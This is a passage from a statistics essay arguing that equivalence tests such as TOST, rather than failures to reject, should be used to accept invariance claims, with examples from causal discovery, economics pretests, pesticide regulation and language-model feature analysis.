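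Hoenig and Heisey also object to computing a detectable effect size afterwards and treating it as an upper bound on the true effect. Suppose the feature passes with a p-value of 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for the shift then runs from −0.02 to 0.77. This includes values well above the minimum detectable departure of 0.56, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the shift is below 0.56 on the grounds that the test would have detected anything larger. *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey* (2024), a blog post about the paper, defends the detectable effect size as a decent rule of thumb but agrees that a confidence interval does the job better. That seems right. The minimum detectable departure describes a design well and is informative to a reader who knows only that a feature passed, but anyone who has the data should look at the interval.

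### Tests for parallel trends in economics

Economists have their own version of the invariance test, and researchers have examined its power more closely. To estimate a policy's effect, economists often compare how an outcome changed in places that adopted the policy with how it changed in places that did not. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Nobody can observe that outcome for the places that adopted the policy, so economists check whether the groups' trends differed beforehand. If they find no statistically significant difference, they usually proceed as if the trends were parallel.

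In *Pretest with Caution*, Roth (2022) examined how informative such a pass is. He searched three leading economics journals from 2014 to mid-2018 and found 70 papers with the relevant kind of plot. Of these, 12 had usable data and met his other criteria, but none of the 12 discussed how large a trend its data could rule out.

For each paper, Roth kept the original number of time periods and the estimated noise, then added a steady difference in trends between the two groups. Roth used two slopes, one that the test would detect 50% of the time and one that it would detect 80% of the time, and calculated how much each would bias the estimated effect of the policy.

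Trends that the tests would detect 80% of the time often produced a bias about as large as the published effect, and sometimes larger. With these trends, a 95% confidence interval would miss the true average effect 98% of the time in the worst of the 12 papers and 14% of the time in the best. With gentler trends, which the tests would detect half the time, the intervals would miss it 9 to 76% of the time, depending on the paper. An economist can therefore conclude little from an 80% chance of detection without also knowing how much an undetected trend could distort the results.

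With the gentler trends, the bias in the average effect was larger among the analyses that passed the test than among all analyses in ten of the 12 papers, by up to 48%. For the effect in the first period after the policy, the bias was up to 103% larger.

The reason is selection. Each estimate measures the gap between the groups relative to the same reference period. If the gap is truly growing, the earlier gaps should be visibly smaller than the one in the reference period, and the test should detect the trend. The test is most likely to miss it when the measured gap in the reference period is too small by chance. That error also makes the later gaps look larger by comparison, which inflates the apparent effect of the policy. Roth proves that, if the estimates all have the same variance and are equally and positively correlated, passing the test worsens the bias from any steadily growing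 or shrinking gap.

Something similar happens in the news-and-novels example. The true shift is 0.3, but the feature passes only if the observed shift is below about 0.39. In the samples where it passes, the observed shift averages about 0.19. An analyst who accepts the feature and then reports the observed shift as a measure of its instability will therefore understate the true shift by roughly a third on average.

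Roth's figures cover only 12 papers and mainly straight-line trends, and a trend that steepens over time would be harder to detect. If journals favour papers that pass, the sample may also contain too many weak tests. Requiring a pass can still help when only some studies have parallel trends, because it removes some of the flawed ones, and this can outweigh the extra bias in those that remain. It does little good if nearly all the studies are flawed or if the test has hardly any power.

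### Power is not an error rate for the claim

Roth recommends power calculations but adds that they do not remove the distortion from selection or guarantee valid inference about the policy's effect. Cohen expected more from power calculations. In a 1988 passage that Hoenig and Heisey quote, he argued that if a study has a 20% chance of missing a given effect and finds nothing significant, the conclusion that the true effect is smaller is itself "significant" at the 20% level.

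Trusting acceptance only when power is known has some merit for a fixed design with a known noise level. With 175 prompts per distribution, the test misses a shift of 0.3 or more at most about 20% of the time. But Hoenig and Heisey point out that the argument assumes the actual power equals the planned power and ignores the observed difference. The 20% figure also applies only to shifts in the mean, the kind of departure used in the calculation.

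The rule can also accept a feature with weak evidence of stability and reject one with much stronger evidence. Suppose an analyst will call a feature stable enough if its shift is below 0.3, and requires a non-significant test with at least 80% power against that shift. With 175 prompts per distribution, an observed shift of 0.2 is not significant, so the feature qualifies, although the 95% confidence interval reaches 0.41. With 5,000 prompts per distribution, an observed shift of 0.05 is significant, so the feature fails, although the interval stops at 0.09. Hoenig and Heisey make the general point that the more precise the study, the smaller the observed difference has to be for the rule to declare two things equivalent, when better data ought to make this easier.

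The problem comes from the cut-off, which limits how often the test rejects when the true shift is zero and doesn't depend on the size of shift the analyst cares about. An equivalence test bases its cut-off on the margin, so it would accept the second feature but not the first.

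## The case for requiring evidence that differences are small

An equivalence test passes a feature only if the data reject the hypothesis that its departure from invariance is at least as large as the margin. If there are too few prompts to tell, the feature fails. The test therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a relationship is stable.

### Exact invariance is rarely true

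One reason to switch to equivalence tests is that the usual null hypothesis, exact invariance, is probably false before anyone collects data. In the discussion published with the 2016 paper by Peters and colleagues, Niels Richard Hansen noted that gene expression unfolds over time, while the data for ICP are snapshots. A structural model of snapshots is at best an approximation, so the invariance assumption is "only approximately true".

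If that is right, every candidate set, including S*, departs slightly from invariance. A powerful test then rejects all of them, and ICP returns nothing. Adding a single environment where invariance fails is enough to cause this. Hansen granted that returning nothing prevents false positives, but did not find it attractive when some of the rejected sets are close to invariant. Hansen asked for a method that could find an approximately invariant model "in a well-defined way".

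Peters and colleagues replied that ICP could be run on pairs of environments and the findings combined, a remedy they also offered for the protein data. This helps when a few environments are bad and the rest are fine, but it does nothing in the situation Hansen described, where every pair differs slightly.

Features of a language model are likely to be in the same position, because any change in the features that the analyst left out affects the residuals. Suppose the mean residual in the news-and-novels example is higher for novels by only 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.04 logits, which changes the odds of "are" over "is" by about 4%. With 50 prompts per distribution, the t-test rejects invariance about 5% of the time, the same as for a perfectly stable feature. With 100,000 prompts per distribution, which is practical for a small model, it rejects invariance 99% of the time, even though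 the feature is equally stable in both cases.

### Two one-sided tests

The usual equivalence test is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. Donald Schuirmann analysed its use in drug regulation in 1987, for deciding whether two formulations of a drug deliver the same amount to the bloodstream. He compared it with the "power approach", which declares two things equivalent when a test with 80% power finds no significant difference.

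For the news-and-novels example with a margin of 0.3 standard deviations, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Fix the margin m = 0.3 before looking at the data.
2. Estimate the shift d between the two distributions and its standard error SE.
3. Test the hypothesis that the true shift is 0.3 or more. Reject it at the 5% level if d lies at least 1.645 standard errors below 0.3.
4. Test the hypothesis that the true shift is −0.3 or less. Reject it if d lies at least 1.645 standard errors above −0.3.
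5. Pass the feature only if both tests reject.

The last three steps amount to one condition:

|d| ≤ m − 1.645 × SE

Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval for the shift, from d − 1.645 × SE to d + 1.645 × SE, must lie inside the range from −0.3 to 0.3. A 90% interval gives a test at the 5% level, and the two tests need no correction, because the true shift can't be above 0.3 and below −0.3 at once. At most one of the two hypotheses is therefore true, and a false pass requires rejecting that one, which happens at most 5% of the time.

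With 50 prompts per distribution, the standard error is 0.2 and the 90% interval is about 0.66 wide. It can't fit into a range 0.6 wide, so no feature can pass, even if its mean residuals are identical in the two samples. The feature in the example, with an observed shift of 0.26, has an interval from −0.07 to 0.59. The severity calculation also gave 0.59, because it uses the same arithmetic. A feature passes TOST exactly when the claim that its shift is below the margin has a severity of at least 95% in both directions.

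Passing becomes possible at 61 prompts per distribution. If the true shift is zero, the power is

2Φ(m/SE − 1.645) − 1

and reaching 80% requires m/SE to be about 2.93. This gives 2 × 2.93² / 0.3², or about 190 prompts per distribution. The table shows how often a feature passes for different true shifts.

| Prompts per distribution | Largest observed shift that passes | True shift 0 | True shift 0.1 | True shift 0.2 | True shift 0.3 |
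|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 37% | 29% | 14% | 5% |
| 190 | 0.13 | 80% | 61% | 25% | 5% |
| 290 | 0.16 | 95% | 78% | 33% | 5% |
| 1,240 | 0.23 | over 99% | over 99% | 80% | 5% |

With an equivalence test, more data make a stable feature more likely to pass, while a feature whose shift equals the margin passes at most 5% of the time. With the ordinary t-test, a small sample makes unstable features more likely to pass.

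An analyst can run both tests on the same data, and the combination is more informative than either.

| | Passes the equivalence test | Fails the equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | any shift is negligible | inconclusive |
| Significant difference | a real but negligible shift | a real shift, possibly a large one |

The feature with 50 prompts is in the inconclusive cell. The feature with a shift of 0.02 and 100,000 prompts is almost certain to show a real but negligible shift, which answers Hansen's complaint for a single comparison. However, an analyst who treats a failed equivalence test as evidence of instability makes the same kind of mistake as one who treats a failure to reject as evidence of invariance.

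### Why a cut-off on the estimate is not enough

A simpler rule would accept any feature whose observed shift is below 0.3. This also solves the large-sample problem, since a shift of 0.02 passes however many prompts the analyst collects, but it ignores the uncertainty in the estimate. If the true shift is exactly 0.3, the observed shift is as likely to be below 0.3 as above it, so the feature passes about half the time at any reasonable sample size, compared with at most 5% of the time under TOST. With 50 prompts, even a feature with a true shift of 0.4 would pass the simpler rule 31% of the time.

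All three rules can be written as a limit on the observed shift.

| Prompts per distribution | No significant difference | Plain cut-off | TOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | below 0.39 | below 0.30 | none passes |
| 190 | below 0.20 | below 0.30 | below 0.13 |
| 5,000 | below 0.04 | below 0.30 | below 0.27 |

The significance test accepts invariance when the observed difference is below 1.96 standard errors, a limit that loosens as the data get noisier. TOST (two one-sided tests) instead requires the difference to be below the margin minus 1.645 standard errors, so noisier data make it harder to pass. With thousands of prompts, TOST gives nearly the same results as checking whether the observed difference is below the margin, and an analyst can use that simpler rule without much harm.

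### Where a margin can come from

A margin defines which departures are too small to matter, and no statistical theory can supply it. The best basis for choosing one is the claim that the result will support. In the running example, 0.3 standard deviations is 0.6 logits. If "are" and "is" start with equal scores, an extra 0.6 logits raises the probability of "are", relative to "is", from 50% to 65%. That change may be tolerable if the claim is only that the feature has something to do with plural subjects, but it is not negligible if the goal is to predict which verb the model will produce.

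Suppose this second analyst can tolerate a change from 50% to 55% at most. The margin is then 0.2 logits, or 0.1 standard deviations. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the margin, so 80% power takes about 1,700 prompts per distribution instead of 190. Economists could set a margin in the same way using Roth's calculations for parallel trends, which translate an undetected trend into a bias in the estimated policy effect.

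The limit on acceptable differences can also be based on ordinary variation. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had to decide how much a pesticide may shrink honeybee colonies and still count as low-risk. Wintermantel, Osterman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* that EFSA set the limit at 10%, based on how much colony size varies anyway. The EU member states' risk managers preferred this approach. Someone studying a language model could similarly measure how much the mean residual differs from one newspaper to another, and allow novels to differ from news by about as much. The groups compared have to be real subgroups, because two random halves of one corpus have a true difference of zero, and the gap between them reflects only the sample size.

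Noise should not widen the margin, but it does when the margin is set in standard deviations. A margin of 0.3 standard deviations permits a shift of 0.6 logits if the residuals have a standard deviation of 2 logits, and 1.2 logits if they have a standard deviation of 4. Leaving causes out of a candidate set increases the residual noise, so a less complete set would get a wider margin. Fixing the margin in logits avoids this.

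A feature that everyone agrees is unstable can be used to check the margin. If its shift between news and novels is 0.25 standard deviations, a margin of 0.3 is too wide, because with enough data the feature would pass. Trials that test whether a new drug is no worse than an established one use a related idea. The margin is often a fraction of the established drug's advantage over a placebo, so that a drug that passes must still be better than the placebo. Choosing the fraction again takes judgement, so a feature known to be unstable is more useful for ruling out bad margins than for picking a good one.

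### Margins chosen after the fact

The feature with 50 prompts would pass with any margin above 0.59. An analyst who looks at the interval before declaring 0.6 negligible guarantees a pass, so the test's 5% error rate no longer applies. The interval remains valid, so the analyst can still say that the data exclude shifts above 0.59 at the 5% level, but can't claim to have shown that the shift is negligible.

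Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what happens when a newer version of a language model takes over the grading of research proposals. They tested whether the old and new versions disagree less when both receive the same facts about each proposal. The facts changed the gap between versions by 0.06 standard deviations, and the smallest margin at which TOST would pass was 0.143. Because nobody had named 0.143 in advance as too small to matter, Zhang and Yang claim only that the data rule out effects of at least that size, a result they call an exclusion bound. For another comparison the bound was 0.427, and they say a result like this should count as inconclusive.

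Their figures also support Hoenig and Heisey's warning about detectable effect sizes. In a comparison of accurate and mismatched lists of a proposal's defects, the minimum detectable effect at 80% power was 0.222, but the exclusion bound was 0.344. Treating the detectable effect as an upper limit would have understated the largest effect the data allowed by about a third.

### Slopes, variances and several environments at once

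TOST tests one quantity, but even a simple linear model requires three comparisons: the mean residual, the slope and the residual variance. Each needs a margin in its own units. If the set must pass all three tests, the false acceptance rate stays at 5% without any correction, because a set that exceeds any one margin would still have to pass the test for that margin. Requiring all three passes lowers power, however. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, a perfectly invariant set will pass all three only 51% of the time.

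Some comparisons also need far more data than others. If the analyst tolerates a ratio of residual variances between 0.8 and 1.25 and the residuals are normally distributed, 190 prompts per distribution are too few for any feature to pass, even one with identical sample variances. Reaching 80% power takes about 690 per distribution. Tests that cover every aspect of the distribution have a more basic limit that reversing the null hypothesis does not remove.

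Adding environments increases the number of comparisons, and ten corpora form 45 pairs. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies*, tried to test several groups jointly and had trouble with both kinds of test. They used data from ECHO, an American programme that pools studies of children's health, to estimate how exposure to secondhand smoke during pregnancy affects birth weight. They adjusted the estimates from three cohorts so that each described the same target population. If the adjustment accounts for everything that changes the effect, the three estimates should agree.

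The estimates were −122, +57 and −1,219 grams, with standard errors of 369, 310 and 529 grams. A joint test that all three effects are equal gave a p-value of 0.109. The usual convention would therefore treat the effects as the same, even though the estimate was more than a kilogram below zero in one cohort and slightly above zero in another.

Liu and colleagues did not accept that conclusion and took the p-value as a sign that the effects may well differ. In their simulations with three trials of 1,000 people each, the test detected a moderately strong unmeasured influence in only 65% of runs, and in 38% with 500 people per trial. They recommend raising the significance level to 10% or 15% for such tests, although these cohorts would still have passed at 10%.

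They then tried an equivalence test, adapting one designed to compare the means of independent groups because they found no direct counterpart to their joint test. All the simulated trials had an unmeasured influence that a good test should have detected. The table shows how often the equivalence test did not find the trials equivalent when that influence was moderate.

| People per trial | Margin 0.5 | Margin 0.25 | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.01 |
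|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 0.2% | 75% | 97% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 22% | over 99% |
| 8,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With the two widest margins, which are the conventional choices, the test missed the problem almost every time. With a margin of 0.1, it did worse as the samples grew. With a margin of 0.01, it flagged nearly everything, but a margin that narrow might also flag harmless differences. Liu and colleagues found no margin that worked and went back to the joint test of equality.

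They attribute part of the failure to the adaptation, because the equivalence test requires independent observations and their weighted observations were not independent. But a properly working equivalence test also passes more often with more data when the true difference is inside the margin, and they saw the same pattern with independent data when the true difference was close to the margin. The conventional margins were probably too wide for this problem, because they scale with the scatter of the individual observations, which weighting can make very large.

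A plain pairwise TOST on the real cohorts would have given a sensible answer. The two estimates that agree best differ by 179 grams, with a standard error of about 480 grams. They would pass as equivalent only with a margin above 970 grams, which is more than a quarter of an average newborn's weight. The data are far too imprecise to show that these cohorts agree, which is clear from the interval but not from the p-value of 0.109.

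### Reversed null hypotheses in other fields

Many causal discovery algorithms start with a graph that links every pair of variables, then remove a link whenever a test fails to reject the hypothesis that the two variables are independent given some of the others. With a weak test, they therefore remove links that belong in the graph, and someone who uses the graph to choose which variables to adjust for may leave out a confounder. *A Cautious Approach to Constraint-Based Causal Model Selection* (Malinsky, 2024) reverses the test, so that the algorithm removes a link only if the test rejects the hypothesis that the association is stronger than a chosen threshold. This limits the chance of removing a link wrongly, and small samples then lead to dense graphs instead of sparse ones. Making the same change inside ICP is harder because Theorem 1 relies on the test accepting S*.

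Political scientists face this problem when they check a natural experiment. They compare the treated and untreated groups on characteristics that the treatment can't have affected, and if they find no significant difference, they treat the groups as comparable. A researcher could improve the chance of passing by throwing data away. Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, argue that researchers should start from the hypothesis that the design is invalid and provide statistical evidence against it.

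In psychology, measurement invariance means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups, such as speakers of two languages. Researchers usually test a series of increasingly strict models and move on to the next whenever the result is not significant. Yuan and Chan (2016), in *Measurement Invariance via Multigroup SEM*, argue that this routine controls neither type of error, and they propose equivalence tests instead. Counsell, Cribbie and Flora (2020) compared the methods by simulation in *Evaluating Equivalence Testing Methods for Measurement Invariance*. The equivalence test was the only method that always kept its error rate below the nominal level, but it needed larger samples than the traditional tests. Counsell and colleagues advised against a more lenient version that Yuan and Chan had suggested to increase power.

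European guidance on pesticides now sets such a standard for industry. Field studies used to test for a harmful effect on honeybees, and regulators often took a non-significant result as evidence of safety. Wintermantel and colleagues cite an estimate that none of 63 studies of one class of insecticides had enough power to detect a 7% reduction in colony size, and fewer than 27% could have detected a reduction of more than 35%. EFSA reversed the test in its 2023 guidance, so a pesticide now counts as low-risk only if the study rejects, at the 20% level, the hypothesis that it shrinks colonies by 10% or more.

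Hotopp and colleagues, risk assessors from industry and public bodies, objected that harmless pesticides would usually fail. To allow for the natural variability of colonies, they proposed measuring the reduction from the lower end of the control group's 90% confidence interval instead of from the group's mean. Wintermantel and colleagues compared the two versions in simulated field studies, with 5,000 runs for each setting. The table shows how often each version passed a pesticide that does more harm than the limit allows.

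| True reduction in colony size | Sites per treatment | EFSA's test | Hotopp and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6 | below 20% | about 50% |
| 12% | 10 | below 20% | 48% |
| 12% | 20 | below 20% | over 40% |
| 15% | 6 | below 20% | about 33% |
| 15% | 10 | below 20% | 26% |

The version proposed by Hotopp and colleagues does not separate harmful from harmless pesticides any better than EFSA's test. When Wintermantel and colleagues adjusted the significance levels so that both tests gave the same protection, the tests passed harmless pesticides equally often. With ten sites, the proposed test had to run at about the 2% level to match EFSA's at 20%. In effect, Hotopp and colleagues had loosened the standard without changing its nominal level. Their version is nominally an equivalence test, but it has the same flaw as the significance test. Its limit becomes more generous when the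 control group is noisier, so a company could improve its chances of passing by running a sloppier study.

### Are margins arbitrary?

The most common objection to equivalence tests is that nobody knows where to put the margin. Two analysts with different margins can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, and an analyst who wants a feature to pass has a reason to choose a wide margin.

The usual reply is that every acceptance rule tolerates some departures, and a significance test leaves them unstated. Nobody chose the cut-off of 0.39 for 50 prompts on the grounds that a shift of that size was harmless. Readers can criticize a stated margin, and those who disagree with it can compare the published confidence interval with a different margin.

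That reply is convincing about the comparison with significance tests, but margins are still hard to choose. The ECHO simulations show that using a conventional margin can be as thoughtless as using a conventional significance level. A margin that is reasonable for one step may also be too wide for a long process. Zhang and Yang caution that their bounds do not rule out effects that are too small to detect in one round but build up over many. An analyst who chains ten features together, each with a tolerable shift, has the same problem if the shifts are all in the same direction.

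### How much more data?

The other main objection is that equivalence testing requires larger samples. In the running example, though, the difference is small if both methods must have 80% power. A t-test needs 175 prompts per distribution to detect a shift of 0.3, and TOST needs 190 to pass a perfectly stable feature with a margin of 0.3. Equivalence testing seems to require far more data mainly when compared with underpowered studies.

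Wintermantel and colleagues make this argument about bees. Hotopp and colleagues had split the control group of a single field study in two, so their simulated studies were half the size of a typical one, and most harmless pesticides could be expected to fail EFSA's test. A study needs nine sites per treatment for a harmless pesticide to pass 80% of the time, and about 34 for one that shrinks colonies by 5%. But EFSA's earlier guidance, which required 80% power to detect a 7% reduction, implied 41 sites.

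The figure of 190 prompts is optimistic for a similar reason. It assumes a true shift of exactly zero, but the argument for equivalence testing began with Hansen's point that exact invariance is rare. If the true shift is 0.1, well inside the margin, reaching 80% power takes about 310 prompts per distribution, and if it is 0.2, about 1,240. Features that are stable enough but not perfectly stable will often fail the equivalence test, even though the method was supposed to accept such features when a significance test would reject them.

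Analysts can reduce the sample size they need by reducing noise. Adjusting for each colony's initial size cut the number of sites needed from nine to six or seven for a harmless pesticide, and from 34 to about 25 for one with a 5% effect. With prompts, an analyst can write each sentence in both a news and a fictional style, keeping the subject and grammar the same. If the residuals of matched sentences have a correlation of 0.5, 95 pairs give the same precision as 190 unmatched prompts per distribution.

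A looser significance level also makes the standard easier to meet. EFSA's 20% level helps harmless products pass, but it also lets a pesticide exactly at the limit pass one time in five, which is a lot for a safety test. At that level, the news-and-novels comparison would need about 100 prompts per distribution instead of 190. EFSA treats every pesticide that fails as high-risk, because a regulator has to decide one way or the other. Someone studying a feature can instead report that the result is inconclusive and collect more prompts.

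## Which conclusion is drawn from the accepted sets

The harm from a false acceptance depends on how the analyst draws a conclusion from the accepted sets. Suppose that in the wheat example a test wrongly accepts {price} along with the true causal set. An analyst who reports only the variables common to all accepted sets omits rainfall and fertiliser but claims nothing false, but one who reports the smallest accepted set wrongly concludes that price alone determines the harvest.

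The table applies four rules to three tests, each weaker than the one above it. The third rule takes the union of the minimal accepted sets, which are those that contain no other accepted set.

| Accepted sets | Intersection | Smallest accepted set | Union of minimal accepted sets | Endorsing {price} as stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {rainfall, fertiliser}, {rainfall, fertiliser, altitude} | rainfall, fertiliser | rainfall, fertiliser | rainfall, fertiliser | no claim |
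| the same two, and {price} | nothing | price: wrong | rainfall, fertiliser, price: partly wrong | wrong |
| the same three, and the empty set | nothing | no causes at all: wrong | nothing | wrong |

Low power only shrinks the intersection, but it makes the smallest accepted set and the endorsement of {price} wrong. The union is wrong when power is moderate and empty when power is very low.

### Why perfect data leave many invariant sets

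Even a perfect test accepts many sets, so the analyst must choose a rule for drawing a conclusion from them. For example, a field's altitude gives no further information about its yield once its rainfall and fertiliser are known, so adding altitude to the set doesn't change the predictions in any country. Patel's proof applies this argument to every variable that is not a consequence of the target.

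An analyst can add or leave out each harmless variable separately, so ten of them produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 invariant sets. In a simulation with eight candidate variables, Patel's test accepted S* plus one harmless variable 92 to 100% of the time. Increasing the sample from 500 to 2,000 did not change this, as expected, because these sets really are invariant.

Patel also proves that S* is the smallest invariant set under two conditions. The environments must differ enough that no set lacking a direct cause is invariant, and no set containing a consequence of the target is invariant. If both conditions hold and the test makes no mistakes, the intersection of the accepted sets and the smallest accepted set both equal S*. The two rules give different answers only when the test makes mistakes or the environments don't differ enough. Data can't fully confirm the conditions, because the conditions rule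 out effects that happen to cancel.

### When the intersection is empty

Heinze-Deml and colleagues looked for the causes of national fertility rates among nine variables, using continents as environments. At the 10% level, their test accepted three sets:

- {under-five mortality}
- {infant mortality, imports, urban population}
- {infant mortality, education spending, exports, GDP per capita}

No variable is in all three sets, so the intersection is empty. Choosing the smallest accepted set would make under-five mortality the only direct cause. The union of the minimal sets contains seven of the nine candidates. An analyst could also endorse the third set as a stable explanation of fertility without contradicting the test results.

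Infant mortality and under-five mortality are so highly correlated that either can substitute for the other, so neither is in every accepted set. Heinze-Deml and colleagues use defining sets to recover some information in such cases. A defining set shares at least one variable with every accepted set, and no smaller subset of it does. The fertility data have seven defining sets, and the most useful is {infant mortality, under-five mortality}. If the test accepts S*, this pair must share a variable with S*. So with probability at least 90%, at least one of the two mortality rates is a direct cause of fertility. This assumes that the nine candidates include all the direct causes, and Heinze-Deml and colleagues acknowledge that some may be missing.

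Like the intersection, a defining set becomes less informative but not wrong when power is low. If the test had also accepted {GDP growth}, the defining set would have grown from two variables to three, and the conclusion would have been that at least one of the three is a cause. If the test had accepted the empty set, there would have been no defining set.

*On the error control of invariant causal prediction* generalises this from "at least one" to a count. For any group of variables R that the analyst picks, even after seeing the data,

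number of direct causes in R ≥ the smallest overlap between R and any accepted set

with probability at least 1 − α. The proof is again short. If the test accepts S*, then S* is one of the sets over which the analyst takes the minimum. Each extra accepted set can only lower the bound.

A lower bound on the number of causes can be much more informative than the intersection. In the data on American pupils, ICP identified two causes of earning a degree. *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* finds, with 90% probability, that at least five of a group of eight variables are direct causes, although the data do not show which five. In a simulation with ten candidates, eight of them true causes, ICP identified 1.37 causes on average at the 5% level, while the lower bound for all ten candidates averaged 3.24. The paper recommends using the bound instead of the intersection because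 the bound also reproduces ICP's result, though doubts about the environments apply equally to both.

Analysts can make predictions in the same cautious way. Heinze-Deml and colleagues computed an interval from each accepted set and took the union of these intervals, so an extra accepted set can only widen the result. They left out one continent at a time and predicted how fertility in its countries had changed between 1973 and 2008. Intervals with a guaranteed coverage of 80% contained the true change 88% of the time. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method that used all nine variables without regard to causality, had intervals that contained it 61% of the time.

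### The smallest accepted set

The smallest-set rule makes a stronger claim than the intersection, because its output is taken to be the complete set of causes. For the claim to be right, the test must accept S* and reject every smaller set. If the test wrongly accepts even one smaller set, the rule returns a smaller set instead of S*.

Patel compared the two rules in the simulation with 1,000 variables, which used five environments. The program tested sets of one to four variables from the ten candidates left after screening. If several sets tied for smallest, it chose the one that predicted the target best. The table gives averages over the eight simulated models. Overlap is the number of variables in both the output and S*, divided by the number in at least one of them.

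| Sample size | Single variables accepted, of 10 | Four-variable sets accepted, of 210 | Overlap with S*, smallest set | Overlap with S*, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.8 | 25 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

At 500 samples, the smallest-set rule often stopped at a single wrong variable, while the intersection of the accepted sets was empty. The test accepted 0.8 of the ten single variables on average, so it rejected 92% of them, more than the conventional 80% target for power. The rule still failed because one acceptance among the ten was enough to make it stop.

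At 2,000 samples, on average at least three of the four accepted four-variable sets must have been wrong, since only one can be S*. The intersection still contained no false variables, whereas the smallest-set rule included an average of 0.62 per run. The smallest-set rule had the higher overlap because it included more of the direct causes, an average of 53% compared with 41% for the intersection. An analyst who wants a shortlist for further experiments might reasonably prefer this rule.

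At 1,000 samples, the intersection contained 0.38 false variables per run. Patel traces them to runs in which the test rejected S*, but screening may also have contributed. Screening kept only 81% of the direct causes at that sample size, so in at least two of the eight runs S* was not among the candidates and the test could not have accepted it. In a variant with 200 variables, the intersection contained 0.62 false variables per run even at 2,000 samples.

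Patel warns that stopping the search at the smallest size at which any set passes, and intersecting only the accepted sets of that size, is as fragile as the smallest-set rule. If the test wrongly accepts one single-variable set, the search ends before it reaches S*, and the intersection contains only that wrong variable.

Nguyen and Sabuncu (2024), in *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing*, propose a related rule that picks the minimal accepted set that predicts the target with the smallest error. They prove that the direct causes predict the target at least as well as any set that contains none of its consequences. Their proof that the method finds S* assumes that every invariance test gives the right answer, and they say that its behaviour with imperfect tests is hard to analyse. In the wheat example, price may predict yields better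 than rainfall and fertiliser do, so if the test wrongly accepts {price}, the rule will tend to choose it.

The method nevertheless did well on the yeast data, where 20 of the 30 predictions from a faster version were right by the usual criterion. This version was about as accurate as ICP over the first eight or so predictions, and it stayed accurate over more predictions than ICP did. Someone who can check each prediction in a laboratory may find this rule more useful than one that guarantees few errors but identifies few causes.

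### The union of minimal sets

Suppose rainfall has the same distribution everywhere and countries differ only in how much they subsidise fertiliser. The subsidy affects the yield only through how much fertiliser farmers use. Then {fertiliser} and {subsidy} are both invariant, and their intersection is empty. *Invariant Ancestry Search* would report both variables. The paper proves that with a perfect test, the union of the minimal invariant sets contains only direct or indirect causes of the target. The union also contains everything that ICP reports and is itself invariant. The intersection often isn't invariant, so the union is more useful for making stable predictions.

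But this guarantee requires both faithfulness (the assumption that effects don't cancel) and a test with power. The union includes every variable from every accepted minimal set, so one falsely accepted minimal set can put a non-cause into the report. A very weak test avoids this error because it accepts the empty set, which is then the only minimal set, so the report is empty. The error can occur when the test is just strong enough to reject the empty set but too weak to reject other wrong sets.

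The paper's remedy is to make the empty set harder to reject. In simulations with a threshold of one in a million for the empty set, the median probability that the report contained only true causes was 87% in one configuration and 100% in all the others. With the ordinary 5% threshold, the report was rarely empty, but the median was lower, down to about 80%. With a threshold of one in a trillion and only 100 observations, the report was always empty.

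For the yeast data, the analysts used the one-in-a-trillion threshold, which excluded 3,631 of the 6,170 target genes. They also accepted a single gene as invariant only if its p-value was above 0.25 instead of the usual 0.05. The higher threshold causes more false rejections but fewer false acceptances, which were the bigger danger for this rule. Even so, seven of the 23 predicted pairs were right. Tightening the threshold for the empty set to 10⁻¹⁵ raised the share of correct predictions above 80%, but left five or fewer predicted pairs.

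### One named set or feature

Someone who writes "this explanation held on every distribution we tried" is using the fourth rule. The analyst has one set or feature in mind, tests it, and endorses it because the test found no change. No other set can correct a false acceptance, so if the feature is unstable, the probability of a false claim is 1 − power, which is 68% for the feature in the news-and-novels example.

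Testing on more distributions helps less than it seems to. In the ten-corpus version of the example, only the novels have the shift, and the power to detect it was about 16% after correcting for multiple tests. The unstable feature would still pass on all ten corpora about 80% of the time, allowing for a few false alarms in the other comparisons.

The fourth rule is also a poor way to identify causes, even with a perfect test. In the example with two direct causes, A (plural subjects) and B (dialogue), A alone is not invariant because novels contain more dialogue, so a perfect test would reject A even though it affects the output. Conversely, the subsidy passes on its own although it has no direct effect on the yield. Patel notes that invariance is a property of sets, so a variable outside S* can be invariant by itself while a direct cause generally is not.

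Algorithms that build causal graphs by removing links also treat a failure to reject conditional independence as a finding of independence. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) points out that a wrongly removed link can cause the algorithm to give other links the wrong direction.

### An equivalence test inside ICP

The proof of Theorem 1 does not hold if ICP uses an equivalence test, which accepts only the sets that are demonstrably close to invariant. The proof requires the test to accept S* with probability at least 1 − α. An equivalence test instead limits the probability of false acceptance, so it accepts S* with probability equal to its power, which can be lower than 1 − α.

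The probabilities below are for a single comparison of means with a margin of 0.3 standard deviations, assuming that the true shift for S* is exactly zero.

| Prompts per distribution | Significance test accepts S* | Equivalence test accepts S* |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 0% |
| 100 | 95% | 37% |
| 190 | 95% | 80% |
| 290 | 95% | 95% |

If S* must pass separate tests of the mean, slope and variance, each with 80% power, Theorem 1 guarantees a correct report with probability about 51% instead of 95%.

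{rainfall, fertiliser} and {rainfall, fertiliser, altitude} are equally invariant, but their estimated shifts differ slightly by chance. If the first set narrowly fails the equivalence test and the second narrowly passes, altitude is in every accepted set and ICP wrongly reports it as a cause. If tariffs differ only a little, a set that includes price could even pass more often than S*. Price reflects the yield, so including it leaves less noise in the residuals, which makes a margin in fixed units easier to meet.

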